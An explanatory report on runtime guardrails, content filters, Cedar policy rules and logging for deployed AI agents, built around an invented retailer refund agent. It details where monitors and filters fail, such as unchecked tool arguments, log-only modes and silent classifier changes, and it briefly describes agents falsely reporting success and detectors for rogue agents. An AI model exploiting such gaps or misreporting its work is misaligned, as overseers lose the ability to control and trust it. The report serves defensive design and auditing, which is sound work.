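# Runtime guardrails and monitoring for deployed AI agents, and what stays inspectable when several services share the controls

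## What a deployed agent is made of and who runs each part

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can choose actions and carry them out through tools, such as looking up an order, changing a booking or refunding a payment. Runtime guardrails are checks that can flag, change or block what a working agent receives, says or does. Monitoring means reading an agent's behaviour and records to find trouble. In business use, an agent's parts usually come from several companies, and each may filter, block or log on its own terms. Guardrails and monitoring would be fairly simple if one company built and ran the whole agent.

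Deloitte surveyed 501 senior business leaders in the United States between April and June 2026. According to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), 15% of the companies ran coordinated groups of agents at scale, 43% were expanding their use of agents, and 42% were still testing small numbers of them. These shares add up to 100%, so the survey seems to have left out companies with no agents. Deloitte also sells consulting to companies that want to expand their use of agents.

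### One request, step by step

A language model alone takes in text and produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic model as a model plus a harness, the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its state.

Suppose a customer asks an online retailer for a refund because the kettle in her last order came with a cracked lid. The harness puts together the text the model will read: standing instructions from the retailer, a description of each available tool, and the customer's message. The model then outputs either a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In this case, the model requests a function that fetches the order. A tool call is only text until some program acts on it, so nothing has happened outside the conversation yet. The harness runs the function,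 adds the result (one kettle, £40, delivered on Tuesday) to the conversation, and sends the updated conversation back to the model.

On a later round, the model outputs a call to create a refund, with the payment's reference number and the amount, £40. The harness sends this call to a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents, which the payment company runs. The call travels over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tool servers. The company's software makes the refund and returns a result. The harness adds this result to the conversation too, and the model produces a last message telling the customer that her £40 is on its way.

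*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes much the same loop in its own harness, except that the harness also checks at the end of a round whether the conversation has grown past a threshold and needs compacting. Once a harness has replaced earlier rounds with a shorter version, a log of the full conversation no longer shows what the model was given.

An agent that meets an obstacle may also report a success that never happened in its last message to the customer. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) describes this problem and argues that better instructions to the model are the weakest remedy. Ordinary code should check the agent's claim against what actually happened. For the kettle, the evidence of a refund is the payment company's result, not the agent's message.

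De Macedo's paper gives four conditions for a harness: a loop in which each step depends on the result of the last, tools that can alter the outside world, active choice of what enters the model's context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. He treats guardrails as one piece of the harness. That fits his subject, coding agents such as Claude Code, where a single program often contains every part, but it is too narrow for the refund agent, where guardrails also run at the model company, at the payment company and in between.

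### The refund agent and its owners

This report uses the retailer's agent, an invented example with ordinary parts, throughout. The model belongs to a model company. A cloud company's agent service hosts the harness, which the retailer's developers built with an open-source orchestration framework, a library for constructing agents. A gateway between the harness and the payment company's tool server can inspect and block the traffic that passes through it. A returns-checking firm runs a sub-agent, a second agent to which the first hands the job of judging whether a customer's claim is sound and how much to pay. The retailer's harness treats the sub-agent as another tool. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) similarly lists sub-agent calls alongside ordinary function calls among the operations that a harness produces from a model's output.

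The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use and answers for it.

| Part | Who runs it | Who can change it | Who holds its logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model company | Model company; the retailer picks a version | Model company |
| Cloud agent service | Cloud company | Cloud company changes the service, the retailer its settings | Cloud company, which shows the retailer some of them |
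| Orchestration framework | Retailer, inside its own code | Outside maintainers publish versions; the retailer chooses when to upgrade | Retailer, if its code writes any |
| Gateway | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer |
| Payment tool server | Payment company | Payment company | Payment company; the retailer can look up its refunds |
| Claim-checking sub-agent | Returns-checking firm | Returns-checking firm | Returns-checking firm |

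The gateway is the only part for which the table lists the retailer in every column. Other deployers' tables will differ (some rent the gateway, some build the sub-agent themselves), but few will list the same organization for every part.

The payment company Stripe's tool server shows how much the owner of a part can decide. Its documentation, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, lists "Create refund" among the available operations and marks it as needing human confirmation. A customer's administrators can switch the server off for their whole team or revoke one user's sessions, but Stripe itself controls larger changes. From December 2026 the server will refuse full-access secret keys and any restricted keys that lack an "Agent" tag, so an agent still using one of those keys will lose access even though its deployer has changed nothing. Stripe's *Activity logs* describes a preview service through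 which account holders can retrieve a security history showing who created which key, who changed a role, and who altered the settings for moving money. That history would help the retailer find out whose key made a refund, but not why the agent asked for it.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is probably the best survey of how control is divided among companies. It covers 30 widely used agent products, drawing on public information and correspondence with developers. Nearly all of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and twenty supported MCP. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent, whereas HubSpot's agent builder runs on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to business customers. For products like HubSpot's, Staufer and colleagues conclude that neither the platform nor the business customer fully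 controls the other's contribution or can see into it. The platform cannot anticipate every use, and the business customer cannot inspect the model's underlying behaviour. No company in the index, including OpenAI, had more than limited control over what happens at outside tools.

The deployer is responsible by default for coordinating the parts. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* that current agent platforms leave organisation-level authority and audit to the surrounding deployment. They make this point to motivate their own design, which they have not validated in production, but the observation fits the table above, where none of the five outside suppliers has agreed to explain a refund from start to finish.

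### Preventing, recording and repairing

Oversight of a running agent consists of preventing bad actions, recording what the agent does and repairing what goes wrong. Prevention stops a bad action before it takes effect, for example with a content filter that classifies text or a policy engine that applies written rules to a proposed action. Records let people later establish what the agent did and on what basis. Repair means halting the agent, undoing what can be undone and correcting the cause. A cap on refunds is a form of prevention, while a log entry for each refund is only a record. By de Macedo's criterion the log entry is not a control, because it doesn't change what happens, but the retailer needs it to know which refunds to reverse.

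Organisations seem furthest behind on recording what agents do, though most of the figures come from companies that sell products to address the problem. In Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 28% of just over 285 IT and security professionals could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or a system across all their environments. About 45% had end-to-end session tracing, a linked record of each run, while 19% had none of the tracing and logging controls in the question and 17% were unsure. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing identities, commissioned the survey and dates the fieldwork to September and October 2025, so the figures are a year old. Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring software for data and AI, asked a different question and got a similar result. In its *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI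 Agents* (2026), 47% of the 165 engineers and technical leads who build agents said that their systems were easily traceable from end to end when something goes wrong.

Both firms benefit from a low figure, but respondents were rating their own employers, which may push it up. The agent index, which does not promote a product, also suggests a low figure. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether anyone can monitor individual runs. This evidence is limited because a feature may exist without being publicly documented. Together, these sources support no stronger claim than that respondents put the figure at about half.

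Thorough testing before release is worth doing, and for some dangers it is better than runtime controls, but it cannot replace them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data, where fixing the model is more reliable than having every company that builds on it add a separate safeguard. But the paper also explains that a model company cannot foresee risks that arise only once somebody has put its model into a particular harness, with particular tools, in a particular business. The model company in our example does not know about the returns-checking firm, so it cannot test for risks specific to that firm's setup.

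The retailer should test the assembled agent instead, but other companies can change parts of it the next day. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a tool definition, unlike a software library that a developer installs once, can turn malicious after a deployer has come to trust it. Harmless changes are a problem too, because if the returns-checking firm revises its sub-agent on a Thursday, Wednesday's test results describe the previous version of the agent.

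The retailer may also not know what to test for. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists three reasons why the organisation accountable for an AI system may not know about a risk in it. A supplier may know about the risk but not disclose it, most likely for commercial confidentiality. The supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way two suppliers' technologies interact and appear only in use. Better disclosure would address the first problem but do little about the other two.

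*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that before deployment one can examine code and configuration but not behaviour that has yet to occur, so even a perfect test would leave a gap. If a customer disputes a refund in November, the retailer may learn from a September test what the agent tends to do, but the test contains no record of her refund. Investigators can't fill that gap with certainty afterwards, because they have only the surviving evidence to work with.

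### Four questions about one refund

Whether people can inspect an agent's action comes down to four questions:

1. Did a control see it? That is, did the action pass through a point where some guardrail or logging software could read it?
2. Did anything record it?
3. Can the deployer obtain the record?
4. Can the deployer verify the record?

We call an action inspectable if the answers to all four questions are yes. The questions apply to individual actions, and the answers can differ widely between actions in the same agent run.

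Suppose that in the kettle example, the customer mistakenly receives a £240 refund on a £40 order. The retailer's gateway blocks only refunds above £250, so it allows the call. The clerk who confirms the refund sees the amount and a note that the returns-checking firm has approved the claim.

The refund itself can be inspected. The gateway read and logged the call, and the payment company has its own entry, which the retailer can look up. The two entries agree on the amount and the time. Neither company could easily alter both records alone, so each record is a rough check on the other.

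The conversation log shows that the order was worth £40 and that the sub-agent answered "approve, £240", but not where the £240 came from. Inside the returns-checking firm, the sub-agent had called a product catalogue, which returned the price of a case of six kettles. The firm's guardrail checked that call and flagged nothing, and the firm's log holds the call, its arguments and its result. So the answer to the first two questions is yes, because a control checked the action that caused the loss and a log recorded it.

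The retailer asks for the log. Its contract does not mention logs, and the firm declines because the same file contains other clients' claims and the details of its fraud checks. Instead, the firm sends a paragraph attributing the problem to a one-off catalogue error. The answer to the third question is no, and so is the answer to the fourth, since the retailer has nothing to check the explanation against. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one agent delegates to another and the log names the agent that made the final call but not the one that began the task. The retailer's case differs because the link to the origin is recorded, but in a file the retailer cannot open.

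Suppose the firm relents and sends an extract. Its worth would then depend on how the firm keeps its log, for which Nian and colleagues offer a scale of four levels. At the bottom, anyone with access can edit an entry without leaving a sign. One level up, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Above that, each entry carries a digital fingerprint that depends on the entry before it, so that a change to one breaks the links that follow. At the top, a digital signature lets an outsider check the record without relying on the system that produced it. (A signature shows that nobody has altered the entry since the signing. It cannot show that the entry was true or that the log is complete.)

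The upper levels appear to be uncommon. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of records that would reveal tampering. They hand-picked the works, most of which are academic, so the review is limited evidence about commercial practice. If the returns-checking firm keeps its log in an ordinary database table, the extract is at the bottom level, and the retailer must take the firm's word that the catalogue went wrong only once.

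## Content filters on prompts, tool calls and outputs

The returns-checking firm's guardrail checked the catalogue call behind the £240 refund and flagged nothing, which is unsurprising if the guardrail was a content filter. A content filter uses a trained model to score text for some kind of harm. Software then compares the score with a threshold and blocks the text, redacts part of it or only records the result. Companies first built these filters for chatbots and only recently extended them to tool calls, which explains much of what they miss.

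Two open-source releases from 2023 set the pattern for content filters. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained specifically to label a prompt or response as safe or unsafe and give a category of harm. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for placing checks around a model, with one check on the user's input and another on the model's output. Cloud companies now sell hosted services that supply a classifier and run it on a model's inputs and outputs.

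### A filter at work in Microsoft Foundry

Suppose the retailer had built its refund agent on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models and agents. Microsoft's documentation lists four intervention points at which a filter can read text:

- user input, such as the customer's message about her cracked lid
- tool call, such as the request for a £240 refund
- tool response, such as the order record that comes back
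- output, the last message to the customer

Foundry's filters for agents are still in preview and cover only agents built in Foundry's agent service. Someone also has to configure the two points where the filter checks tool use. Otherwise, it may check the customer's message and the final reply but none of the tool calls in between.

At each active point, a classification model rates the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in the text as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft's "safe" rating includes text that mentions violence, for example, in a journalistic or medical context, while "low" covers things like stereotyping and offensive language. Other checks return yes or no. They look for personal information, protected material, attempts by users to make the agent ignore its instructions, and indirect attacks, in which a document or tool result contains instructions meant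 to hijack the agent.

In Microsoft's filter, a threshold of "medium" catches content of medium and high severity. The names are easy to misread, and Microsoft's own table describes "Low" as the least restrictive setting even though it flags the most content. Amazon's scale runs in the opposite direction, with "High" as the strictest setting, according to the AWS documentation page *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Amazon also grades how confident the classifier is that the text is harmful, while Microsoft grades how severe the harm is. A mild but unmistakable insult has high confidence and low severity, so even Amazon's weakest active setting should block it, while Microsoft's medium setting should let it through. An engineer who moved the agent from Amazon to Microsoft and kept every filter on "High" would go from the strictest setting to the most lenient one short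 of off.

The software then acts on the filter's verdict. Foundry can either annotate content, which is a log-only mode, or annotate and block it when a model is used without an agent, but for agents it can only block. The retailer therefore can't run the filter on live agent traffic for a month, count what it would have stopped and adjust the threshold before it affects customers. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode that does allow this, and a mask option that replaces a customer's name or email address with a tag.

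Finally, the filter returns a record to the program that made the request, so the retailer can't count on having it later unless its harness stores it. In a sample response in Microsoft's configuration guide, the record gives a severity and a true-or-false "filtered" value for each category of harmful content, separately for the prompt and the response. According to the guide, each intervention point adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds of delay. A refund run with three tool calls has eight checks (one on the customer's message, two for each call and one on the reply), which add about 0.4 to 0.8 seconds in total.

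### Tool calls at Amazon and Google

Amazon's filter service, Bedrock Guardrails, checks a model's prompts and responses. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* acknowledges that this leaves tool-call arguments unchecked, and that a tool's output can influence the agent before any filter checks it. The post provides code for three extra checkpoints, which developers have to add to their own harness.

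In June 2026 Amazon added two other routes. The first is an API that lets a developer submit text for checking at any step of the agent's loop (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check and never blocks anything (AWS, *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*), so the retailer's own code has to set the threshold and choose the action. A day later, Amazon brought the filters to AgentCore, its platform for running agents, where they can check the inputs of every call to a tool, agent or model behind AgentCore's gateway (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026).

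Google's equivalent, Model Armor, reports a match or no match for each kind of harm. Administrators can set the confidence level of its prompt-injection filter, and an example in Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* sets it to medium.

### Why a harmless-looking call gets through

The £240 refund would probably pass all of the harmful-content filters above, because nothing in the call is hateful, violent or sexual. The refund is wrong for this order, but a call with identical text could be correct for a customer who had bought six kettles. It could also be wrong for a different reason, such as the payment belonging to somebody else or the retailer having already refunded it the day before.

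Amazon's sample code for tool calls has the same limitation. Before a call goes out, the code sends each argument to the filter separately and skips any that isn't text. A program would normally pass a refund amount as a number, so the filter would never receive the £240. Checking numbers too would help little, because "240" looks harmless on its own. A filter on the final message would also miss the problem, because "your £240 is on its way" is polite and true. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a correct final answer doesn't show whether the tool calls behind it were justified.

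Some newer checks, such as Microsoft's task adherence, compare an agent's planned actions with its instructions. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that ignores a budget while booking travel. This kind of check is closer to what the refund agent needs. It could find the mismatch because the conversation contains the £40 price, but the conversation also contains the sub-agent's approval, which a classifier could treat as sufficient authority. A written rule that no refund may exceed the value of the order would be more dependable here.

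*Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) tested fast classifiers for use in agent harnesses and then audited its own results. One tool-call guardrail scored 31% in the first build, but the researchers found that their software had left the user's request out of the test cases. After they corrected this, the guardrail scored 78.7%. This is one guardrail on one set of cases, but it suggests that there is often no way to tell a good tool call from a bad one without the user's request.

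Reading more context with a larger model need not be expensive. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) had 23 models judge coding agents' actions against written rules. The 1.43 million requests to the models cost about $944, or less than a tenth of a cent each. Delay can be a bigger obstacle. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails for agents that act in physical settings, and the slowest had a latency ratio of 20.4 on safe tasks.

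### Detection and false alarms in tests

A filter's accuracy has two parts. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both, so a detection rate is nearly meaningless without the false-alarm rate.

*StepShield* (2026) compared several ways of detecting rogue agents on a test set in which 8.1% of cases were rogue. A language model acting as judge detected 95.4% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. A guard that matched fixed patterns detected 86% but also flagged 78% of the harmless cases, too many for practical use.

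In the embodied-agent benchmark, the false alarm rate depended heavily on what the filter checked. On safe tasks, Llama Guard raised false alarms in 2.68% of cases when it checked what the agent perceived and in 18.39% when it checked the agent's plan. The researchers suggest that a detailed plan is full of action verbs that look riskier out of context. A tool call is also a terse description of an action, so the refund agent may have the same problem, though the benchmark did not test business agents. Llama Guard's checks on perception reduced the agent's completion rate on safe tasks only slightly, from 61.87% with no guardrail to 59.20%.

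Filters on tool responses also need to be tested on the kind of text that tools normally return. The first version of *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* found that prompt injection detectors raised two to three times as many false alarms when harmless text arrived in a tool response instead of a user's message. That test used the same user-style text in both places. When the researchers repeated it with 120 passages typical of tool responses, such as forum posts and encyclopedia paragraphs, the difference did not hold up. A retailer that tests its filter by pasting old chat messages into tool responses would get a similarly misleading false-alarm rate.

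A single threshold also doesn't suit every kind of work. *RAIL Guard* (2026), which presents its own guardrail, scored 4,276 outputs from four models against a fixed pass mark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell below the mark on 46.1% of coding outputs and 0.5% of customer-related ones. Some of the coding failures may have been real, but a team that applied the same pass mark to both would get alerts far more often on coding. Content filtering by GPT-5.2's provider left too few usable outputs in these two areas to calculate a failure rate for that model.

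None of these detection and false-alarm figures describes the hosted filters of Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The companies' filter guides explain settings and actions in detail but don't give error rates. Google's change log mentions "significantly reduced false positives" in one release but gives no number, so a customer has to measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic.

### Rare harms and repeated checks

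Even a good filter produces mostly false alerts when harm is rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000,000 calls, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter flags 95% of the harmful calls and 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 harmful calls and 9,999 harmless ones, so a reviewer would read about 105 false alerts for each real one.

Even a perfect detection rate would add only five real alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.01%.

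*StepShield* reports that 60% of its language-model judge's alerts are real, a much better figure. That result depends on the 8.1% share of rogue cases, which the paper calls realistic, but a retailer would presumably switch off a refund agent that went rogue in one case out of twelve. If the judge's error rates carried over to the million calls above, it would raise about 56,000 false alerts and 95 real ones, so under 0.2% of its alerts would be real.

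If the filter blocks instead of alerting, false alarms disrupt customers' runs, and longer runs are more likely to be stopped. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a clean run with 50 checks has a 0.99^50 chance of passing them all, or about 60.5%. The filter would therefore stop about 39% of such runs at least once. For the eight checks in the refund run, the figure is 7.7%.

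Real checks are not independent, because the same words tend to recur through a run. False alarms therefore cluster in fewer runs, and the overall share of stopped runs is lower than the formula gives. But this clustering also means that some customers are stopped repeatedly. Someone returning a set of kitchen knives, for example, may trip a violence filter at every step.

Each check may also apply many rules. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* counts a clean action as interrupted if any of 23 rules scores 0.5 or more. This seems the right way to count, because if each rule had an independent false-alarm rate of 1%, about 21% of clean actions would trip at least one. The paper's main test set has 25,484 labels but only 252 clean actions for this measure, so a filter that passed all 252 could still have a true interruption rate as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

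### What the customer can inspect

Customers of a hosted filter can usually see the category, the severity or confidence, and the verdict, but not the classifier's weights or training data. So they can learn that a message was rated as medium-severity violence without learning which words led to that rating.

The customer can also read its own settings, but these don't always reflect which controls are running. Microsoft's guided setup recommends spotlighting, a defence against instructions hidden in tool results, for agents that call external tools. But Microsoft's table of supported features lists spotlighting as unavailable for agents, and assigning an unavailable control to an agent has no effect. A retailer that followed the guided setup could therefore believe it had this protection when it didn't.

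Changes to the classifier itself are harder to notice. In *Updates to content filtering*, Donoher (2025) reported that Microsoft's filter blocked the same prompt about 60% of the time for suspected self-harm in his service, which turned incident reports into structured data. A few weeks later the prompt passed consistently, although he had changed neither the prompt nor the settings. A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft publishes no change log for the classifier and can adjust it without changing the API version. One user's experience and an unofficial answer don't prove that the filter changed, but Donoher had no way to find out, and he worried that another silent change could bring the problem back.

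The providers differ a good deal in what they let customers fix in place:

| Filter | What the result shows | Can the customer fix the classifier's version? | Notice of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Category, severity, whether blocked | The guardrail guides describe no such setting | No public change log, according to the volunteer moderator |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Category, confidence, filter strength and action; scores in the newer interface | Only a choice between two tiers | A general feed of documentation changes |
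| Google Model Armor | Match or no match, and the filter version | Yes, for most filters and for a limited time | Dated change log and warnings before retirement |
| Llama Guard on the customer's own servers | Safe or unsafe, and the category | Yes, by keeping the model file | The customer decides when to update |

Amazon's use of the word "version" could mislead. In AWS's *Deploy your guardrail*, a version is a snapshot that the customer takes of its own guardrail. It preserves the retailer's settings but guarantees nothing about the classifier behind them. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, customers can stay on the older Classic tier until they are ready for the Standard one, but the page gives no dated classifier versions within either tier. The interface that Amazon launched in June has "no versions to manage", which AWS presents as a convenience but which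 is a drawback for an auditor. The feed for AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* covers only changes that reach the documentation.

Google offers the most control over filter versions. According to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*, customers can choose a numbered version, and each response includes the version that produced it. When a new version becomes the Stable one, Google keeps the previous Stable version for 90 days and warns customers 30 days before retiring it. The filters for sensitive data and malicious links have no such versions.

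One version number may cover more than one classifier. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists two sets of changes under v4, minor ones on 18 September 2026 and wider improvements to prompt injection detection on 12 November. Version 3 also changed in the two months after its release in May. Google's dates suggest that v3 became Stable only in September, after those changes, so a customer who wants fixed behaviour should probably wait until a version is Stable. The customer should also store the date of each verdict with the version number.

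A change to the classifier matters even if it improves general quality, because the customer chose the threshold for the old scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies a version of this problem in probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. It keeps the probe and its threshold fixed, updates the language model, and counts the guardrail as damaged if its false-alarm rate at least doubles or falls to half or less. In the million-call example, a doubling would add 9,999 false alerts.

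Microsoft advises customers to measure again after they change a guardrail, but this doesn't help with changes customers don't know about. The retailer can partly make up for this by running the same few hundred harmless and harmful examples through the filter every day and looking for verdicts that change. This would reveal a large change to the filter within a day, though not its cause, and a small change might not show up in so few examples.

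The retailer also can't reproduce an old verdict once the provider has withdrawn the classifier. Google plans to retire versions 1 and 2 on 17 December 2026. If version 2 wrongly blocked a refund in November and the customer complains in January, the retailer can show her the stored verdict but can't run her message through the same filter again. It could do so with Llama Guard if someone had kept the model file, the settings and the exact text.

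## Rules checked before a tool call runs

A written rule doesn't depend on a classifier that its provider may withdraw. If the retailer keeps the text of its refund rules and a copy of each request, it can work out in January what the decision should have been in November. A policy engine is the program that applies these rules. Before a tool call runs, the engine checks the call, the caller's identity and any other context against the rules. It then usually allows or denies the call, although some engines can also escalate it to a person.

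Amazon's version, AgentCore Policy, became generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), it checks tool calls at AgentCore's gateway, outside the agent's code. A compliance team can therefore change a refund limit without asking developers to change the agent, and nothing the model outputs can switch the limit off. AgentCore Policy checks only the calls that pass through the gateway.

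### A refund rule in Cedar

AgentCore's rules use Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. AWS's documentation happens to use refunds as an example, and this version for the retailer keeps its limit of $500:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___create_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retailer-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
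  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

- `permit` means that the rule grants permission. A rule can also start with `forbid`.
- The `principal` line requires a caller who has logged in with an access token, a digital pass from a login service.
- The `action` line limits the rule to one tool, the one that creates refunds.
- The `resource` line limits it to calls through the retailer's gateway. (A real rule would have Amazon's full identifier for the gateway here.)
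- `when` introduces the conditions, all of which must hold.
- The two `username` lines check that the token includes a username and that it is "refund-agent".
- The last condition requires an amount below 500.

According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway takes the principal and the username from the login token, the action from the tool's name, and the amount from the tool call's arguments. If the agent requests a refund of $450, the engine compares 450 with the limit of 500 and allows the call.

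Small mistakes in a rule are easy to miss. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes its refund rule as a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule uses `<`, so the engine would deny a refund of exactly $500. Both `<` and `<=` are valid Cedar, so a syntax check would not catch the mistake. The 500 also has no currency or unit. If the payment tool counted in cents, the rule would cap refunds at just under $5.

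### Default-deny and forbid-wins

Cedar allows a tool call if at least one `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does. Otherwise it denies the call, including when no rule matches. The order of the rules makes no difference.

Default-deny protects the retailer when the payment company adds a new tool to its server, because the agent can't use the tool until someone writes a rule that permits it. But a broad `permit` can defeat the $500 limit without anyone editing the limit itself. If a developer fixes an unrelated problem by permitting the refund agent to use every payment tool, a $5,000 refund matches the new rule and is allowed. A `forbid` on refunds of $500 or more is safer, because no `permit` can override it.

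Since June 2026, AgentCore's rules have also been able to call Amazon's content filters. A rule names the kind of harm and the argument to check. According to Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, the filter returns a score from 0 to 1, which the rule compares with a threshold. Developers don't have to write the comparison into the agent, but the checks are somewhat less repeatable than ordinary written rules, because the same rule may produce a different result for the same request if AWS changes the filter's classifier.

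### Trying out rules without enforcing them

AgentCore has two separate log-only settings, one for the engine on a gateway and one for each policy (AWS's word for a rule). AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how they combine:

| | Policy set to active | Policy set to log-only |
|---|---|---|
| **Engine set to enforce** | Gateway enforces the policy | Engine records the result only |
| **Engine set to log-only** | Engine records the result only | Engine records the result only |

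The policy setting lets the retailer try one new rule while the others stay in force. The engine setting turns off enforcement for every rule. This is useful before the first launch but dangerous if someone forgets to change it back, because the gateway would then let a $5,000 refund through even though the engine had recorded a denial. An auditor who finds a denial in the log therefore needs to know how the engine was set at the time.

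The names are also confusing. In AWS's sample list of policies, a violence filter has the status "ACTIVE" but the enforcement mode "LOG_ONLY", so it runs but can't block anything. The list also doesn't show the engine's own setting, which is in the gateway's configuration.

AgentCore reports log-only results in traces and in CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service. If the retailer has turned on tracing for the gateway, the span for each policy check shows which log-only policies matched the request and which would have changed the decision. CloudWatch receives totals, including how often each policy matched and how often it would have changed a decision. These totals help the retailer judge a new rule, but they don't show which customer's refund the rule would have blocked. AWS warns that log-only evaluation is sometimes incomplete and provides a separate metric for this.

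AWS treats a sustained count of zero changed decisions as a sign that a new policy won't block current traffic. This holds as long as the other policies stay the same, because the engine tests each log-only policy against the active policies and ignores the other log-only ones. Suppose the retailer tests two log-only policies together, a `permit` that lets its agent issue store credit and a `forbid` on credits above $50. The engine already denies every store credit request by default, so the `forbid`'s count of changed decisions stays at zero. Its count of matches would still show how many requests were for more than $50, so the retailer should check both counts before activating the policies.

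### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft argues that general policy engines are mature but have no model of an agent's loop, so developers have to decide when to consult them and what information to send. Its Agent Control Specification (ACS) tries to standardise these choices. A developer writes a manifest file that states which rules apply at which points in the loop. At each point, the harness sends ACS a snapshot of the agent's state. ACS evaluates the rules, which can be written in Cedar or Rego, another established policy language, and returns a verdict for the harness to carry out.

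A Microsoft (2026) post from 2 June mentions five checkpoints: input, language model, state, tool execution and output. The current documentation, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, lists eight interception points and has no separate one for state:

- when the agent starts
- when input arrives
- before a model call
- after a model call
- before a tool call
- after a tool call
- before the final output
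- when the agent shuts down

The documentation also lists five verdicts. "Allow" lets the action go ahead, "warn" lets it go ahead but records or displays a warning, and "deny" blocks it. "Escalate" sends the action to a person or system for approval. "Transform" changes the content, for example by removing the customer's card number from a tool result. Microsoft's announcement had only the first four verdicts and treated redaction separately. ACS is still in public preview, so a retailer that adopts it should record which version it used.

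Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* returns "deny" if it runs into an error. It reserves reason codes starting with "runtime_error" for this case, so someone reading the log can tell an engine error from a rule that denied the action. If a rule returns "escalate" and there is no approval system, the harness must block the action. ACS only returns verdicts and relies on the harness to enforce them, so a harness with a bug could receive "deny" and carry out the action anyway.

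By default, ACS leaves tool arguments out of its own logs to protect private data. The entry for a blocked $600 refund would show the decision and the policy that produced it, but not the amount. The retailer would have to store the amount elsewhere and link the two records.

### How well these checks do in tests

Aegis checks tool calls before they run and allows them, blocks them or holds them for a person to review. It supports 14 agent frameworks. In tests by Nian and colleagues, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of checks took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model call typically takes at least a second, so customers would not notice the delay.

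The delay figures are probably the most useful for a retailer. The attack figures are weaker evidence because the researchers curated the test set and may have picked attacks that their tool is good at catching. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) present the tool as their own work in *AEGIS*, and Yuan and Zhao also co-reported these measurements. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample, catching all of them would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. The harmless calls were database queries, file reads, API requests and text processing, so the false-alarm rate for refunds could be quite different.

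Other systems show more of a trade-off. *Parallax* (2026) tested its own checks on 280 attacks and 50 legitimate actions. The default setting stopped 277 attacks and none of the legitimate actions, while the strictest setting stopped every attack but also 36% of the legitimate actions. The three attacks that the default setting missed were ambiguous actions, such as deleting a temporary file, which an evaluator had to judge case by case. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which combines fixed rules with a classifier and a language model. On two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of successful injection attacks and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. Aegis has better numbers, but the tests are too different to rank the systems.

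Tests on individual calls also can't measure how well a system detects harm spread over several calls. *AgentTrust* (2026) includes detectors for seven kinds of multi-step attack, but reports that its test suites could not measure how much the detectors contributed.

### Two $480 refunds on one order

Suppose a customer asks for a $480 refund on a $480 order, receives it, and then persuades the agent that the payment never arrived. The agent requests a second $480 refund. The Cedar rule above allows both, because each amount is below $500 and a standard Cedar policy checks only the current request. A lower limit would reduce the loss from each refund, but the customer could still ask for more refunds.

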